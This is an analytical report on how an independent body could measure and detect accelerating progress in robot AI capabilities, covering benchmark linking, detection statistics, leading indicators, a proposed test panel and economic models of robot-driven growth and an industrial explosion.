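A monitor, meaning any institute or research group that tracks AI capabilities over time, can notice faster progress only if it knows the earlier rate. Measuring that rate requires a long series of comparable scores. No robot benchmark has produced one, so the monitor has to link scores from several short-lived benchmarks.

### Joining short-lived benchmarks

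Joining the scores from an old benchmark to those from its replacement depends on anchors, which are policies that testers have run on both. Suppose an anchor succeeds in 80% of trials on the old benchmark (odds of 4 to 1) and 20% on the new one (1 to 4). If a later policy succeeds in half of its trials on the new benchmark, its odds there are 1 to 1, or four times the anchor's. Four times the anchor's odds on the old benchmark is 16 to 1, so the later policy would have had a success rate of about 94%, although nobody ran it on that benchmark.

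Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes a way to do this for many AI models and benchmarks at once. It borrows item response theory, which education researchers developed to compare students who had taken different exams. In the theory's usual form, the probability that model $m$ succeeds on benchmark $b$ is

$$P=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)}},$$

where $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty, and $\alpha_b$ is how sharply success rises with capability. Software finds the values that best fit all the available scores.

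Random error in the anchors' scores carries over into every later comparison. In the example above, 50 trials on each benchmark would leave a 95% margin of error of about ±170 points on a rating scale where 400 points means ten times the odds. Five equally informative anchors would reduce the margin to about ±76 points. The errors also accumulate each time the monitor replaces a benchmark.

An anchor has to remain available, and anyone can download π0 and run it again in three years, whereas a company can withdraw a commercial language model at any time. But π0 is now too weak to anchor hard tests. On NVIDIA's RoboLab leaderboard, it succeeded in 27 of 420 trials in the group with the highest scores and 1 of 220 in the group with the lowest. The second result is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from 0.01% to 2.5%, a range of more than 900 rating points. A monitor therefore needs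 to add stronger anchors while the old ones can still complete some of the tasks.

Benchmarks stop being useful when models score at the top or bottom of their range. In the humanoid test by Artificial Analysis, GPT-6.2 Astra already had perfect results on three of the ten tasks, and every model reached the goal in every navigation trial. Those tasks can't show further improvement. Robots' Last Exam, which opened to the public on 28 November 2026 with ten scenes from real workplaces, is at the other end. According to Sina's *具身操控双双封0！这份考卷把Fable、Astra丢进真实职场「做奶茶、打咖啡、当收银」* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 both scored zero on its manipulation tasks, so one could be much better than the other without the scores showing it.

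Missing scores are a subtler problem, because developers can choose which benchmarks to report. If a model is equally good on ten benchmarks, each rating has a random error of about 50 points, and the developer publishes only the best three, their average will be about 53 points too high. The rating method also affects accuracy. University of Michigan's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025) describes a test in which researchers used several rating systems to rank models from part of two sets of human comparisons, then checked the rankings against the rest. The Bradley-Terry method was accurate only when every model had a similar number of comparisons. Glicko, a system used in e-sports, worked better when the numbers were uneven.

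### The Robot Intelligence Index

Playground, a company that evaluates robot policies, publishes the Robot Intelligence Index, which attempts to put results from different robot benchmarks on one scale. A policy rated 400 points above another has 10-to-1 odds of outscoring it on the same benchmark, and each additional 120 points or so doubles those odds. π0, the best policy in the index in October 2024, is rated about 1250. GPT-6.2 Astra is rated 2051, so its odds of outscoring π0 are about 100 to 1.

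Playground reported in November 2026 that the leading policy's odds of beating π0 had doubled about every five months for two years, and about every five weeks since September. Its other measures also began rising faster. On five benchmarks it has tracked since January 2025, the share of tasks that the best policy completes at least 80% of the time rose from 17% to 25% in a year, then to 43% in three months. On precision tasks, the leader's odds rose 21-fold in those three months after a year of no measurable progress.

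The five-week figure comes from fitting a smooth curve to a few uneven steps. Playground's ratings and growth figures imply the following gains.

| Period in 2026 | Points gained by the leader |
|---|---|
| Late August to the release of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September | About 65 |
| 3 September to early November | 36 |
| Eight days in November, with Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra | 281 |

For about two months after GPT-6 Astra's release, the leading score rose roughly four points a week, slightly slower than the two-year trend. Nearly three quarters of the three-month gain came from two releases in November. Another strong release in December would support the five-week figure, while a winter without strong releases would undermine it.

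The five-month figure also depends on the period measured. Between August 2025 and August 2026, the leader's odds rose only 2.4-fold, or one doubling every nine or ten months. Dedicated robot models are still improving at about the two-year rate, so the acceleration is mainly in language models.

Some ratings rest on very little data. GPT-6.2 Sol's rating comes from a single robot benchmark, and the RoboColosseum results gave little reason to expect a ranking on one robot to hold on another. Playground also sells evaluations, so news of rapid progress could bring it customers. Someone with no financial stake in the result should recompute the index from the published scores.

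The Ember-0 test makes it unlikely that the November jump was only an artefact of the index. 量子位 reports that the test's score is a plain average over the same 16 tasks for both versions of Astra, so a change in the mix of benchmarks cannot explain why the success rate doubled. The odds of success rose about 2.9-fold in the 75 days between the two releases, equivalent to doubling every seven weeks. However, these are odds of completing a task, whereas Playground's are odds of outscoring a rival, and two releases are too few to establish a trend.

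### How long detection takes

Suppose progress had accelerated smoothly from a doubling every five months, or about 5.5 points a week, to a doubling every five weeks, or about 24 points a week. The leader would then move away from the old trend by about 18.5 points a week.

A monitor can measure this by rating the leader once at the start and again $t$ weeks later. With $n$ comparisons against opponents of similar strength, each rating has a standard error of about $347/\sqrt n$ points. The difference between the two has a standard error $\sqrt2$ times as large. The expected departure from the trend reaches the 5% significance level when

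$$18.5\,t=1.96\times 347\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}},\qquad\text{so}\qquad t\approx\frac{52}{\sqrt n}\text{ weeks}.$$

At that point the monitor has only a 50% chance of detecting the change, because random error can make the measured gap larger or smaller than the true gap. Reaching an 80% chance takes about 1.4 times as long. If the monitor tests only once a quarter, it may also wait up to 13 weeks for the next test.

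| Comparisons for each rating | Expected gap reaches the 5% level | 80% chance of detection | First figure plus a 13-week wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16 weeks | 23 weeks | 29 weeks |
| 25 | 10 weeks | 15 weeks | 23 weeks |
| 100 | 5 weeks | 7 weeks | 18 weeks |
| 400 | 3 weeks | 4 weeks | 16 weeks |

At the faster rate, the leader's odds would rise about 12-fold in 18 weeks. Increasing the number of comparisons from 100 to 400 would speed up detection by less than three weeks, while testing monthly instead of quarterly would shorten the longest wait for the next test by about nine weeks.

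The opponents must be close to the leader in strength. GPT-6.2 Astra would lose only about one of 100 comparisons with π0, and losing none or three instead would change its rating a great deal. The standard error would be about 175 points, compared with 35 against an equally strong opponent. The calculation also treats the old trend as exact, although the figures for 2025 and 2026 show that it is not.

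### When a new kind of system appears

A jump is easier to detect than a gradual acceleration, as long as the monitor tests the system that jumped. The November gain of 281 points would be clear from a single pair of ratings with 100 comparisons each, where the 5% threshold is 96 points. With ten comparisons each, the threshold is 304 points, and the monitor could easily miss the gain.

RoboDojo's public leaderboard ranked trained robot policies, so more trials of those systems would not have revealed the September 2026 advance, which came from a general-purpose language model, GPT-6 Astra. Even a monitor who tested that model would have seen only a small advance by tracking the highest score, because it led the best robot policy by only about 33 rating points. Its gain over GPT-5.5, an older language model, was about 600 points. A monitor should therefore track scores separately for each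 kind of system, including the kinds that currently do badly.

A monitor could have detected the advance with a small test that gave each new language model one attempt at each of RoboDojo's 42 tasks and raised an alarm at three or more successes. The test would raise a false alarm for a model as weak as GPT-5.5 about 0.6% of the time and miss a model as strong as Astra about 0.2% of the time. It would have cost about $1,000 per model, based on the roughly $23 per trial implied by Galbot's token counts.

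Scores from other fields can't safely replace this test. Across 21 language models, Playground found a rank correlation of 0.81 between coding ability and robot ratings. But GPT-6.2 Astra rated 382 points higher than its coding scores predicted, based on the trend among earlier models, and Fable 5.2 rated 190 points higher. Adding a measure of general ability to the prediction barely reduced these gaps. Two other new models, Gemini 4 Carbon and Kimi K3.1 Pro, stayed close to the trend. Playground's explanation is that laboratories have begun fine-tuning their models for robots, but it acknowledges that public results can't establish this.

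AI developers could detect a rapid advance earlier than anyone else. Before releasing a model, any developer could run a test as small as Anthropic's Project Fetch and give the results to a monitor.

### Time horizons across domains

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, is best known for measuring their time horizons. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time, where length means how long a skilled person needs. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimates horizons on nine benchmarks. For most of them, it assumes that the chance of success on a task that takes a person time $t$ is

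$$P=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta\log_2(h/t)}},$$

with an adjustment for lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions. Here $h$ is the horizon, and $\beta$ is how strongly difficulty depends on length. On METR's software tasks, $\beta$ averages about 0.6, so doubling a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8.

Horizons for software, mathematics and science questions ranged from 50 to more than 200 minutes in 2025 and doubled every two to six months. Driving was the only physical skill in the main comparison. The horizon for Tesla's driver-assistance software doubled about every 20 months. METR counted an hour without a disengagement as success at an hour-long task. If disengagements happen at a constant rate, with an average of $k$ minutes between them, the horizon is $k\ln2$, so a car that averages 100 minutes between disengagements has a horizon of 69 minutes.

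The driving trend is weak evidence that physical skills improve slowly. It is based on trips reported by Tesla drivers, who may have used the software only where they expected it to work. METR thinks Waymo was probably far ahead, but METR didn't have the data to include it.

Robot manipulation appears only in the appendix, through RLBench, a set of simulated tasks. For 18 of these tasks, METR used the length of RLBench's demonstrations as the human completion time. Time may be a poor measure of difficulty here. A person could play a short tune on a toy piano or put a few clothes in a washing machine in about a minute, yet GPT-6.2 Astra always succeeded at the tune and never finished loading the clothes. For this reason, METR excluded from its main analysis benchmarks where length is only weakly linked to difficulty, and it lists checking the link on RLBench as future work. A monitor should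 make that check before reporting a time horizon for robots.

Even the software series has gaps. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that an evaluation takes at least one to two weeks and that METR may skip some releases. The May 2026 update had no result for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7, and METR considered measurements above 16 hours unreliable. A less well-funded group monitoring robotics would probably miss more releases, unless it committed in advance to a short test it could always run.

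### Capability scales and forecasts

The OECD compares AI with human abilities on nine scales, each with five levels. Two of them, manipulation and robotic intelligence, are physical. On the manipulation scale, putting toy blocks in a container is a level 2 task, setting a table is level 3, unloading a dishwasher is level 4 and helping a person dress is level 5. The robotic intelligence scale covers how well a robot combines movement with planning, social interaction and ethical judgement. The OECD put AI at level 2 on both scales as of November 2024.

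These scales are better for explaining what robots can do than for detecting change. To reach a level, a system must reliably show most of the abilities at that level. GPT-6.2 Astra doubled its predecessor's success rate on Ember-0 but still failed more than half its trials, so it probably would not have changed the manipulation rating.

The ratings also rest on limited evidence. For manipulation, the OECD found 11 benchmark tasks at the lower levels and no benchmark that covered level 4 or 5 comprehensively. For robotic intelligence, it relied on published research, workshops and interviews. *The OECD AI exposure measure* (2026) uses the scales to estimate which occupations AI could affect, so an outdated manipulation rating that is too low could make manual jobs look less exposed to AI than they are.

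Forecasts can change much faster, since a forecaster can respond to a video on the day it appears. But many forecasting questions about advanced AI cover only work that a person could do at a computer, so an earlier forecast date on one of them is not evidence about robots. The forecasting site Metaculus wrote two well-known questions about when general AI would arrive. One required a system that could hold a conversation, pass exams and play a video game. Only the other required a robot, which had to assemble a model car from written instructions.

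It would be more useful to ask forecasters for the highest success rate on a fixed set of real-robot tasks by a certain date. If their 90% ranges are well calibrated, the result should be above the range only 5% of the time. The forecasts would also record what informed people expected, which makes it harder to claim afterwards that a jump was predictable. In August 2026, forecasters who had watched only trained robot policies would probably not have predicted Astra's success, but their forecasts would at least have shown in September that it was a large surprise.

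### Leading indicators

A leading indicator is a quantity that tends to change before a capability does. The indicators below are ranked from most to least useful. Their lead times are rough because only one indicator, progress on individual steps, has a clear public example.

| Rank | Indicator | Likely lead time | Cost to collect | Ease of gaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Progress on individual steps of a task | Weeks to months | Low, if the monitor already runs trials | Hard, if the monitor does the scoring |
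| 2 | Training hours per new task | Months | Moderate | Easy for companies, hard if the monitor does the training |
| 3 | Interventions per hour of work | Months before wide use, none before the capability itself | High without a reporting rule | Easy, through the definition |
| 4 | Hours of robot data collected | Months to a year | Low | Easy, by recording dull or repetitive data |
| 5 | Computing power used to train robot models | Months | High, because companies keep it secret | Easy, by counting robot training as general training |
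| 6 | Orders for motors, gears and sensors | Months before shipments | Moderate | Moderate, through orders that buyers later cancel |
| 7 | Prices of robots and robot control | Little or none | Low | Easy, through subsidies |

The best example of progress on individual steps is the kitchen test by Berman and colleagues, published eight weeks before GPT-6 Astra's release. But this indicator can mislead. In that test, the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 touched and gripped objects more often than Claude Mythos Preview because it made more mistakes and corrections, but it completed fewer tasks, so the monitor should track both steps and completed tasks.

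Training hours per task measure transfer more directly. Physical Intelligence estimated that 1 to 20 hours of data were enough to fine-tune π0 for a variety of tasks (quoted in Clark, *Import AI 402*, 2025). Galaxea's 2026 figure of about ten hours looks similar, but the tasks and required success rates may have been very different. The figure can also reach zero. Dream Labs' *Zero-Shot to New Robots* (2026) advertises a model that controls new two-armed robots without any recordings from them, and GPT-6 Astra needed no demonstrations. In such cases, the monitor could measure success with no training and again after one hour of demonstrations.

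The amount of robot data has grown quickly. Toyota's 2025 models learned from about 1,700 hours of demonstrations, while *Xiaomi Robotics 1* reports more than 100,000 hours. The totals are not directly comparable, because Xiaomi used handheld recording devices instead of robots. More data may also bring less progress than the growth suggests. A roboticist interviewed in Béchard's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* thinks each step towards working in more varied conditions takes about ten times as much data. By that rule, the increase from Toyota's total to Xiaomi's amounts to slightly less than two steps. If Astra learned to control robots without robot data, a monitor could not have predicted it from the growth in such data.

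Training compute has the same weakness, since nobody outside a laboratory can tell how much of a general-purpose model's training helped it control robots. Component orders are a better indicator of how many robots a company hopes to sell than of what those robots can do. They would help predict how fast an existing capability could spread.

Dream Labs says a capable pair of arms can cost as little as $2,000, and it charges from $3 an hour for its model. Cheap hardware makes it easier for thousands of people to try a new model, so someone may notice an advance sooner. The cost of a completed task is not a fully independent sign of progress, because it depends on the success rate. On the hardest tasks in one real-robot benchmark, Playground found that the best language model succeeded once in ten attempts, at about $115 in model fees per success. If it succeeded nine times in ten, the cost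 would fall to about $12 with no change in the model's price.

Data on interventions arrive late, because a company has to put robots to work before anyone can count how often people intervene. The data are still worth collecting, since they can show whether an advance on benchmarks has reached real workplaces.

### A monitoring plan

A practical plan would center on a fixed panel of 24 real-robot tasks, 16 public and eight hidden, with 30 trials of each. Ember-0 is a good template for the public tasks. It includes pulling a towel to reach a toy, tilting a tray to roll a ball into a bowl and following an instruction on a hidden note. People record each completed step, missed grasp and collision. The panel would also need tasks with unfamiliar objects and rooms because, as Epoch AI warns, nobody should assume that a robot's skills transfer unless a test has shown it.

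At Ember-0's pace of 480 trials a day, testing one model would take a day and a half. It would require about 29 hours of work if each trial took as much labour as in the OpenVLA comparison. Fees for a commercial language model would be about $4,000 to $17,000, based on the $5 to $23 per trial that earlier tests implied.

The monitor would test every major general-purpose model and robot policy within two weeks of release, whether or not the developer mentioned robots. All language models would use the same control software and the same limits on steps and time. In each round, the monitor would also rerun a downloadable policy such as π0.5 as a reference. If the reference score changed by more than chance would explain, something in the test station would probably have changed.

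Hidden tasks are necessary because developers can train for anything they know about. Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) reports the company's results on a public list of household challenges only months after the list appeared. The roboticist in Béchard's article finds the company's work impressive but doubts that it would still work with a different table, different lighting and a different sock. Stanford's *Challenge Leaderboard* lists results on both public and hidden tests for a simulated household contest. Of the top two teams, Comet had the higher success rate on the public test (14.4% against 11.2%) but the lower one on the hidden test (11.4% against 12.4%). Another team's rate dropped from 12.8% on the public test to 7.6% on the hidden one.

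For a commercial model, the monitor also needs a guarantee that the developer will not store the camera images. METR already requires zero data retention for its private tasks. Each year the monitor could publish two of the hidden tasks and replace them. It could run several anchors on both the old and new versions so that results stay comparable across years.

The plan needs rules for when to raise an alarm, fixed before the results arrive. Suppose the best model two months ago succeeded in 40% of trials on the public tasks. If the odds of success double every five months, the best model now should score about 47%. With 480 trials of each model, chance alone would produce a score more than about five points higher 5% of the time, so the alarm would go off at 52%. If the odds doubled every five weeks, the best model now would score about 69%.

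If the monitor tested 30 models a year and all of them exactly matched the trend, this rule would produce 1.5 false alarms annually. After each alarm, the monitor should rerun both the new model and the old leader, in random order from the same starting positions. If it confirms only gains that pass the same threshold again, the false-alarm rate falls to $0.05\times0.05$, or 0.25% per model, which is about one false confirmation every 13 years. A model that was really ten points above the trend would pass both tests about 87% of the time.

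| Trigger | False alarms from the first test | What the monitor does next |
|---|---|---|
| A model scores 5 points above the trend | At most 1.5 a year with 30 models | Reruns the model and the old leader |
| A language model's success rate rises significantly above that of earlier language models | 5% per model | Reruns both, even if robot policies still lead |
| A model succeeds 3 times in 30 at a task that nobody had completed in 143 trials | At most about 2.5% per task and model | Repeats the task with new objects |
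| Public scores rise 9 points more than hidden scores | About 5% per model | Checks whether the developer trained for the public tasks |

The third rule uses the number of failed T-shirt trials on Ember-0 before GPT-6.2 Astra. Even 143 failures are compatible with a true success rate of about 2%, so one success is not enough to show an advance. With five such tasks and 30 models a year, the rule could produce nearly four false alarms a year in the worst case, so it also needs a second test.

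An independent body should run the panel, with no funding from the developers it tests. The tools are starting to appear. According to Y Combinator, the evaluation company Robocurve has released an open framework, Inspect Robots, which other testers could use. The plan would still miss any model that a company keeps for its own use, unless the company lets the monitor test it before release.

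## Why physical ability matters for economic growth

Forecasts of how much AI will speed up the economy differ enormously. Experts surveyed for *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) expected US growth of around 4% a year if AI surpasses people at many cognitive and physical tasks. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, calculates that a fully automated economy could double its physical output roughly every year. According to Karger and colleagues, experts disagree mainly about what very capable AI would do to the economy, and much less about how soon it will arrive.

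Robots are central to the disagreement over economic takeoff, a large, lasting rise in the growth rate caused by AI and robots. AI that can't do physical work might produce a burst of growth, but people would still have to lay bricks, wire buildings and mine copper.

### How far thinking alone could raise output

Suppose an economy's output, $Y$, depends on the amount of cognitive work, $A$, and physical work, $L$:

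$$Y=\left[(1-\phi)A^{r}+\phi L^{r}\right]^{1/r}.$$

The weight $\phi$ is the share of income that goes to physical work when $A$ and $L$ both equal 1. The exponent $r$ measures how easily one kind of work can replace the other. If $r$ is below zero, the economy needs both kinds, just as an architect can't make up for missing bricklayers by drawing more plans.

Take $\phi=0.5$, $r=-1$ and both inputs at 1, so that output is also 1. If AI multiplies cognitive work by ten, output rises to $1/(0.05+0.5)$, or 1.82. A hundredfold increase brings it to 1.98. As $A$ grows without limit, the term $(1-\phi)A^r$ shrinks to zero, which leaves

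$$Y_{\max}=\phi^{1/r}L.$$

In this example the ceiling is 2, so unlimited cognitive work only doubles output. The table shows how the ceiling changes with $\phi$ and $r$. Economists usually describe $r$ through the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma=1/(1-r)$, which is higher when one kind of work can more easily replace the other.

| Physical share, $\phi$ | $r=-0.33$ ($\sigma=0.75$) | $r=-1$ ($\sigma=0.5$) | $r=-2.33$ ($\sigma=0.3$) |
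|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 64 times | 4 times | 1.81 times |
| 50% | 8 times | 2 times | 1.35 times |
| 67% | 3.4 times | 1.5 times | 1.19 times |
| 80% | 1.95 times | 1.25 times | 1.10 times |

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, derive the same ceiling from a model with many tasks. They set $\sigma$ at 0.3 and suppose cognitive workers earn a third of GDP. If AI did all of those workers' tasks infinitely well, GDP would rise by less than a fifth. Software makes up about 2% of GDP, so with $\sigma$ at 0.5, infinite software would raise GDP by about 2%.

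Jones and Tonetti call the tasks that hold output back "weak links". The idea builds on a 2019 paper by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, who showed that growth can stay modest even when machines do nearly everything, because the remaining tasks limit output. Their model also allows explosive growth if AI fully automates the production of both goods and ideas.

Computing is the best historical example. Jones (2026) notes in the slides *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that people carry about 100 million times as many transistors in their pockets as in the early 1970s. Information technology still accounts for only a few per cent of US value added, because its price fell about as fast as its quantity rose.

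The weakest part of the argument is the value of $r$. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) uses $\sigma=0.5$ but acknowledges that published estimates range from below one to above one. If $\sigma$ is one or higher, the ceiling disappears. The estimates also come from ordinary changes in prices and technology, so applying them to a millionfold increase in cognitive work is a long extrapolation.

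A low ceiling doesn't rule out a few years of very fast growth either. Doubling output over five years takes growth of about 15% a year. Korinek and colleagues reach that rate in their extreme scenario, in which AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and GDP is 32% higher than it would be without AI. They stop their model at 2030 largely because it includes no rapid advance in robotics.

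### Human workers directed by AI

The ceiling of 2 assumes that the amount of physical work stays the same. But if AI takes over office work, office workers can look for physical jobs. If half the workforce did cognitive work, and all of them became builders, nurses and mechanics as good as the existing ones, physical work would double and the ceiling would rise from 2 to 4.

Binder and the weak-link economists appear to contradict each other largely because they make different assumptions about whether workers can move to the tasks that machines can't do. Suppose machines can do 95% of tasks infinitely well. With $\sigma=0.3$, Jones and Tonetti's formula gives only a 3.6-fold gain, because it holds human work on the other 5% fixed. Binder argues that if people still have to do one task in 20, production can grow 20-fold before it needs more workers, because everyone freed from the other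 19 can help with that task. Adding this movement of workers to Jones and Tonetti's formula would raise the gain to about 72-fold.

Real workers move between occupations much less easily. An accountant can't become an electrician in a week, although an AI system that watches through a camera and explains each step could shorten the training. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought begin their argument in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) with this kind of guidance. They think people working under AI direction could raise physical output about tenfold within a few years, before robots take over the work.

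AI instructions to human workers seem unlikely to raise output tenfold on their own. Even if the physical workforce doubled, each worker would have to become five times as productive. Good instructions can prevent mistakes and idle time, but they don't make a person lift faster, so most of the gain would have to come from better machines and better-organised factories. AI direction could still matter a great deal in the first few years, when robots are scarce.

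### What changes when robots supply physical work

Once cognitive work is practically unlimited, output in the formula is $\phi^{1/r}$ times $L$. Doubling physical work then doubles output, whereas in the example it would have raised output by only a third before AI. An extra unit of physical work also becomes four times as valuable, so progress in purely cognitive AI increases the reward for building robots that can do physical work.

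Robots would have little effect on national output at first. If they do 1% of physical work and their number doubles every year, total physical work rises by only 1% in the first year. After six or seven years, they do as much physical work as people do. GDP figures could therefore look ordinary during the years when a government has the most time to prepare.

Jones and Tonetti simulate this kind of gradual automation. If machines keep improving as they have in the US private sector since 1950, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. In their fast case, machines throughout the economy improve as quickly as they have in the computer sector. Growth then passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Infinite income is a sign that the model has left out some physical limit, but the earlier years still show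 how slowly growth accelerates at first.

A later version in Jones's slides reaches 13%. In *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor objects that even this is too slow and expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, because automation will happen sooner than Jones assumes. Jones replies to the general point in a paper with the same title as the slides, arguing that growth speeds up only after "the vast majority" of weak links have gone. His example is self-driving cars, which have taken more than 20 years since the DARPA contest of 2005.

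Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, put the chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even. They define explosive growth as world output rising more than 30% above its previous peak in a year. In one of their models, an economy saves a share $s$ of its output and spends it on AI workers and other capital. Growth exceeds 30% if the cost of an AI worker, $\bar c$, satisfies

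$$\bar c\le s^{10/7}\times \$150{,}000.$$

They estimate $\bar c$ at about $15,000, which requires saving 20% of output, a normal rate for a rich country. But their estimate covers only computing. If every AI worker also needed a $100,000 robot that worked the same hours as a person, the economy would have to save 83% of its output. If each robot did the work of three people, the required rate would fall to about 45%. Whether the condition is realistic therefore depends on how many hours robots can work without help.

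In *GATE* (2025), an economic model from Epoch AI, growing investment in computing lets AI do a larger share of all tasks, which raises output and pays for more computing. The model includes the cost of expanding quickly, and users can add a resource in fixed supply, such as land. Its main weakness for this question is that it doesn't separate manual from cognitive tasks, so it cannot represent a world where AI can do accounting but not laundry. *GATE* also leaves out the cost of data and acknowledges that this may make its timelines too optimistic, particularly for physical tasks.

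### Robots that build robots

None of these formulas shows how fast the robot workforce itself could grow. A simple model does. Let $R$ be the number of robots, and suppose that each works $h$ hours a year and spends a share $s$ of that time on building more robots. A new robot takes $H$ robot-hours in total, including the work of mining the metal, making the parts and building the extra factory space. A share $d$ of all robots wears out each year. The stock then changes by

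$$\frac{dR}{dt}=\frac{s\,h\,R}{H}-d\,R,\qquad\text{so}\qquad g=\frac{s\,h}{H}-d.$$

With $s=0.5$, $h=H=6{,}000$ and $d=0.2$, growth is $0.5-0.2$, or 30% a year. The stock doubles every $\ln 2/0.3 \approx 2.3$ years. On average, a robot lasts five years and builds two and a half others in that time.

| Change to the example | Growth rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 2.3 years |
| Robots spend 80% of their time building | 60% | 1.2 years |
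| A new robot takes 3,000 hours | 80% | 10 months |
| Robots do only 3,000 hours of useful work a year | 5% | 14 years |
| Robots last two and a half years | 10% | 7 years |
| A new robot takes 15,000 hours | 0% | Never |

Growth depends on a difference between two numbers, so a modest error in either one can change it a lot. The stock in the example doubles in 2.3 years, but it would take 3.5 years if $h/H$ were 20% lower and 1.7 years if it were 20% higher. If $H$ were calculated from human working times but robots were only half as efficient as people, as UBTECH's founder said of factory humanoids, the doubling time would rise from 2.3 years to 14.

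Nobody measures any of the four terms well. Companies rarely publish the hours their robots work or how often people step in, which together determine $h$. Most humanoids were sold too recently for anyone to have seen many wear out, so $d$ is a guess. Owners will choose $s$, and they may prefer to rent their robots to warehouses.

$H$ is the hardest to estimate. At $30 an hour, a $30,000 robot takes at most 1,000 hours of labour to make, even if its whole price goes to wages along the supply chain. But a growing stock of robots also needs more machine tools, buildings and power plants. In the fastest of Binder's main cases, the economy grows at a rate of 0.79 a year. If robots worked around the clock, spent all their time building and wore out at 20% a year, $H$ would have to be about 8,900 hours to match that rate. Most of that labour would therefore go into this other equipment and infrastructure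 rather than the robot itself.

The model also assumes that robots can do every job involved. Suppose each new robot still takes 100 hours of human work and a million people are each available for 2,000 hours a year. Production can't exceed 20 million robots a year, however many robots already exist. Growth would level off until engineers automated the remaining tasks.

### How fast factories could make robots

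People will build most of the first robots in ordinary factories, so early growth depends on human workers, suppliers and prices. In *How quickly could robots scale up?*, Benjamin Todd starts from a price of about $100,000 per humanoid and production of perhaps 10,000 a year. He assumes costs fall by 20% each time production doubles, as they did for solar power. A thousandfold increase in production is about ten doublings, which would cut the price to about $11,000.

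The result depends heavily on the 20% figure. Todd cites estimates of 5 to 40% from other industries. Ten doublings at 5% would lower the price only to about $60,000, while 40% would lower it to about $600, which would barely cover the cost of the metal and motors. The starting price also varies with the kind of robot. Binder notes that the child-sized Unitree G1 already sells for around $13,500, although a cheap robot is useful only if it is strong and dexterous enough to do the work.

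Todd thinks converted car factories might make a billion robots a year in less than five years. Production would have to multiply by ten every year, starting from 10,000 a year. In an online discussion of his estimate, he argued that profit margins of 90 to 99% would give companies a huge incentive to expand. Another participant expected production to reach a billion within about a year of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

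History suggests a slower start. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) examines cases in which a war or another shock suddenly raised demand. In the fastest case, US synthetic rubber production grew 4.65-fold a year during the Second World War, but building the industry still took four years. Growth in US fighter plane production rose from 1.25-fold to 2.8-fold a year.

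Denain and Rivière then ask what would happen if capable robots caused such a shock at the end of 2027.

| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Recent doubling time | Clearly achievable yearly rate by end of 2030 | More ambitious rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months | 2–5 million | 8–15 million |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years | 100–200 million | 300–500 million |

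They don't trust the six-month doubling time for humanoids, because it starts from a tiny base and most buyers want the robots for research or marketing. Robotic arms, which can do much of the work inside a factory, are a more established product. Makers produced about 570,000 in 2025, and at the recent growth rate, annual production would take eight years to double.

The tightest limit on humanoid production is the supply of precision reducers, the gears that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into a slow, strong one. Even if no other industry used any, current output would be enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year. Very dexterous hands could triple the number of reducers each robot needs, which would cut that number to about 170,000. New reducer factories take six to nine months to build in China at best, and two years or more in most Western countries.

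Ten million humanoids, each doing 6,000 hours of work a year at human speed, would equal 30 million full-time workers. That is 18% of the US labour force but less than 1% of the world's. A successful production boom would therefore transform some industries by the early 2030s without yet replacing most physical work.

Denain and Rivière deliberately leave out robots that build robots, which they expect to matter only after companies have put many capable robots to work. Their figures apply to the first few years of a boom, and the self-building model to what might come later.

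### The industrial explosion

An industrial explosion is rapid growth in which automated factories build more automated factories. Davidson and Hadshar expect it to follow the stage in which AI directs human workers. They estimate that robots and factories could copy themselves about once a year with current physical technology, and faster as that technology improves.

Binder reaches a similar figure with much more detailed data. Part 1 of his series *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) uses US government tables that record what each of about 400 industries buys from every other. Let $x_i$ be the output of industry $i$. For each unit that industry $j$ produces, it uses up $a_{ij}$ units of product $i$, needs $k_{ij}$ units as equipment or buildings, and loses $w_{ij}$ units of that capital to wear each year. If the whole economy grows at rate $g$ and reinvests everything, then

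$$x_i=\sum_j\left(a_{ij}+w_{ij}+g\,k_{ij}\right)x_j .$$

The maximum growth rate is the highest $g$ for which every industry can meet the others' demands. Binder models an economy in which computers and robots costing $30,000 each replace human workers, and industries otherwise work as they do now. The economy then doubles in about 15 months if companies use their equipment at today's rate, or in about 10.5 months if factories run nearly all the time. If robots and computing cost ten times as much, doubling takes just over two years.

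The robots pay for themselves in about six weeks, so their price has little effect on the result. The machines, metals and buildings around them take much longer to reproduce. Binder's calculation also assumes that the economy already makes the right mix of goods, whereas the real economy makes too many consumer goods and too few machine tools.

Part 2 of the series models the change from today's economy. Energy is the slowest important industry to expand because it is already large and power plants need a lot of capital. With realistic savings and construction delays, energy output takes roughly four to five years to double after full automation. In one typical case, the second doubling takes another 2.3 years. In the model, there are more than 20 million robots by about the fourth year and, if factories run around the clock, hundreds of millions by the eighth.

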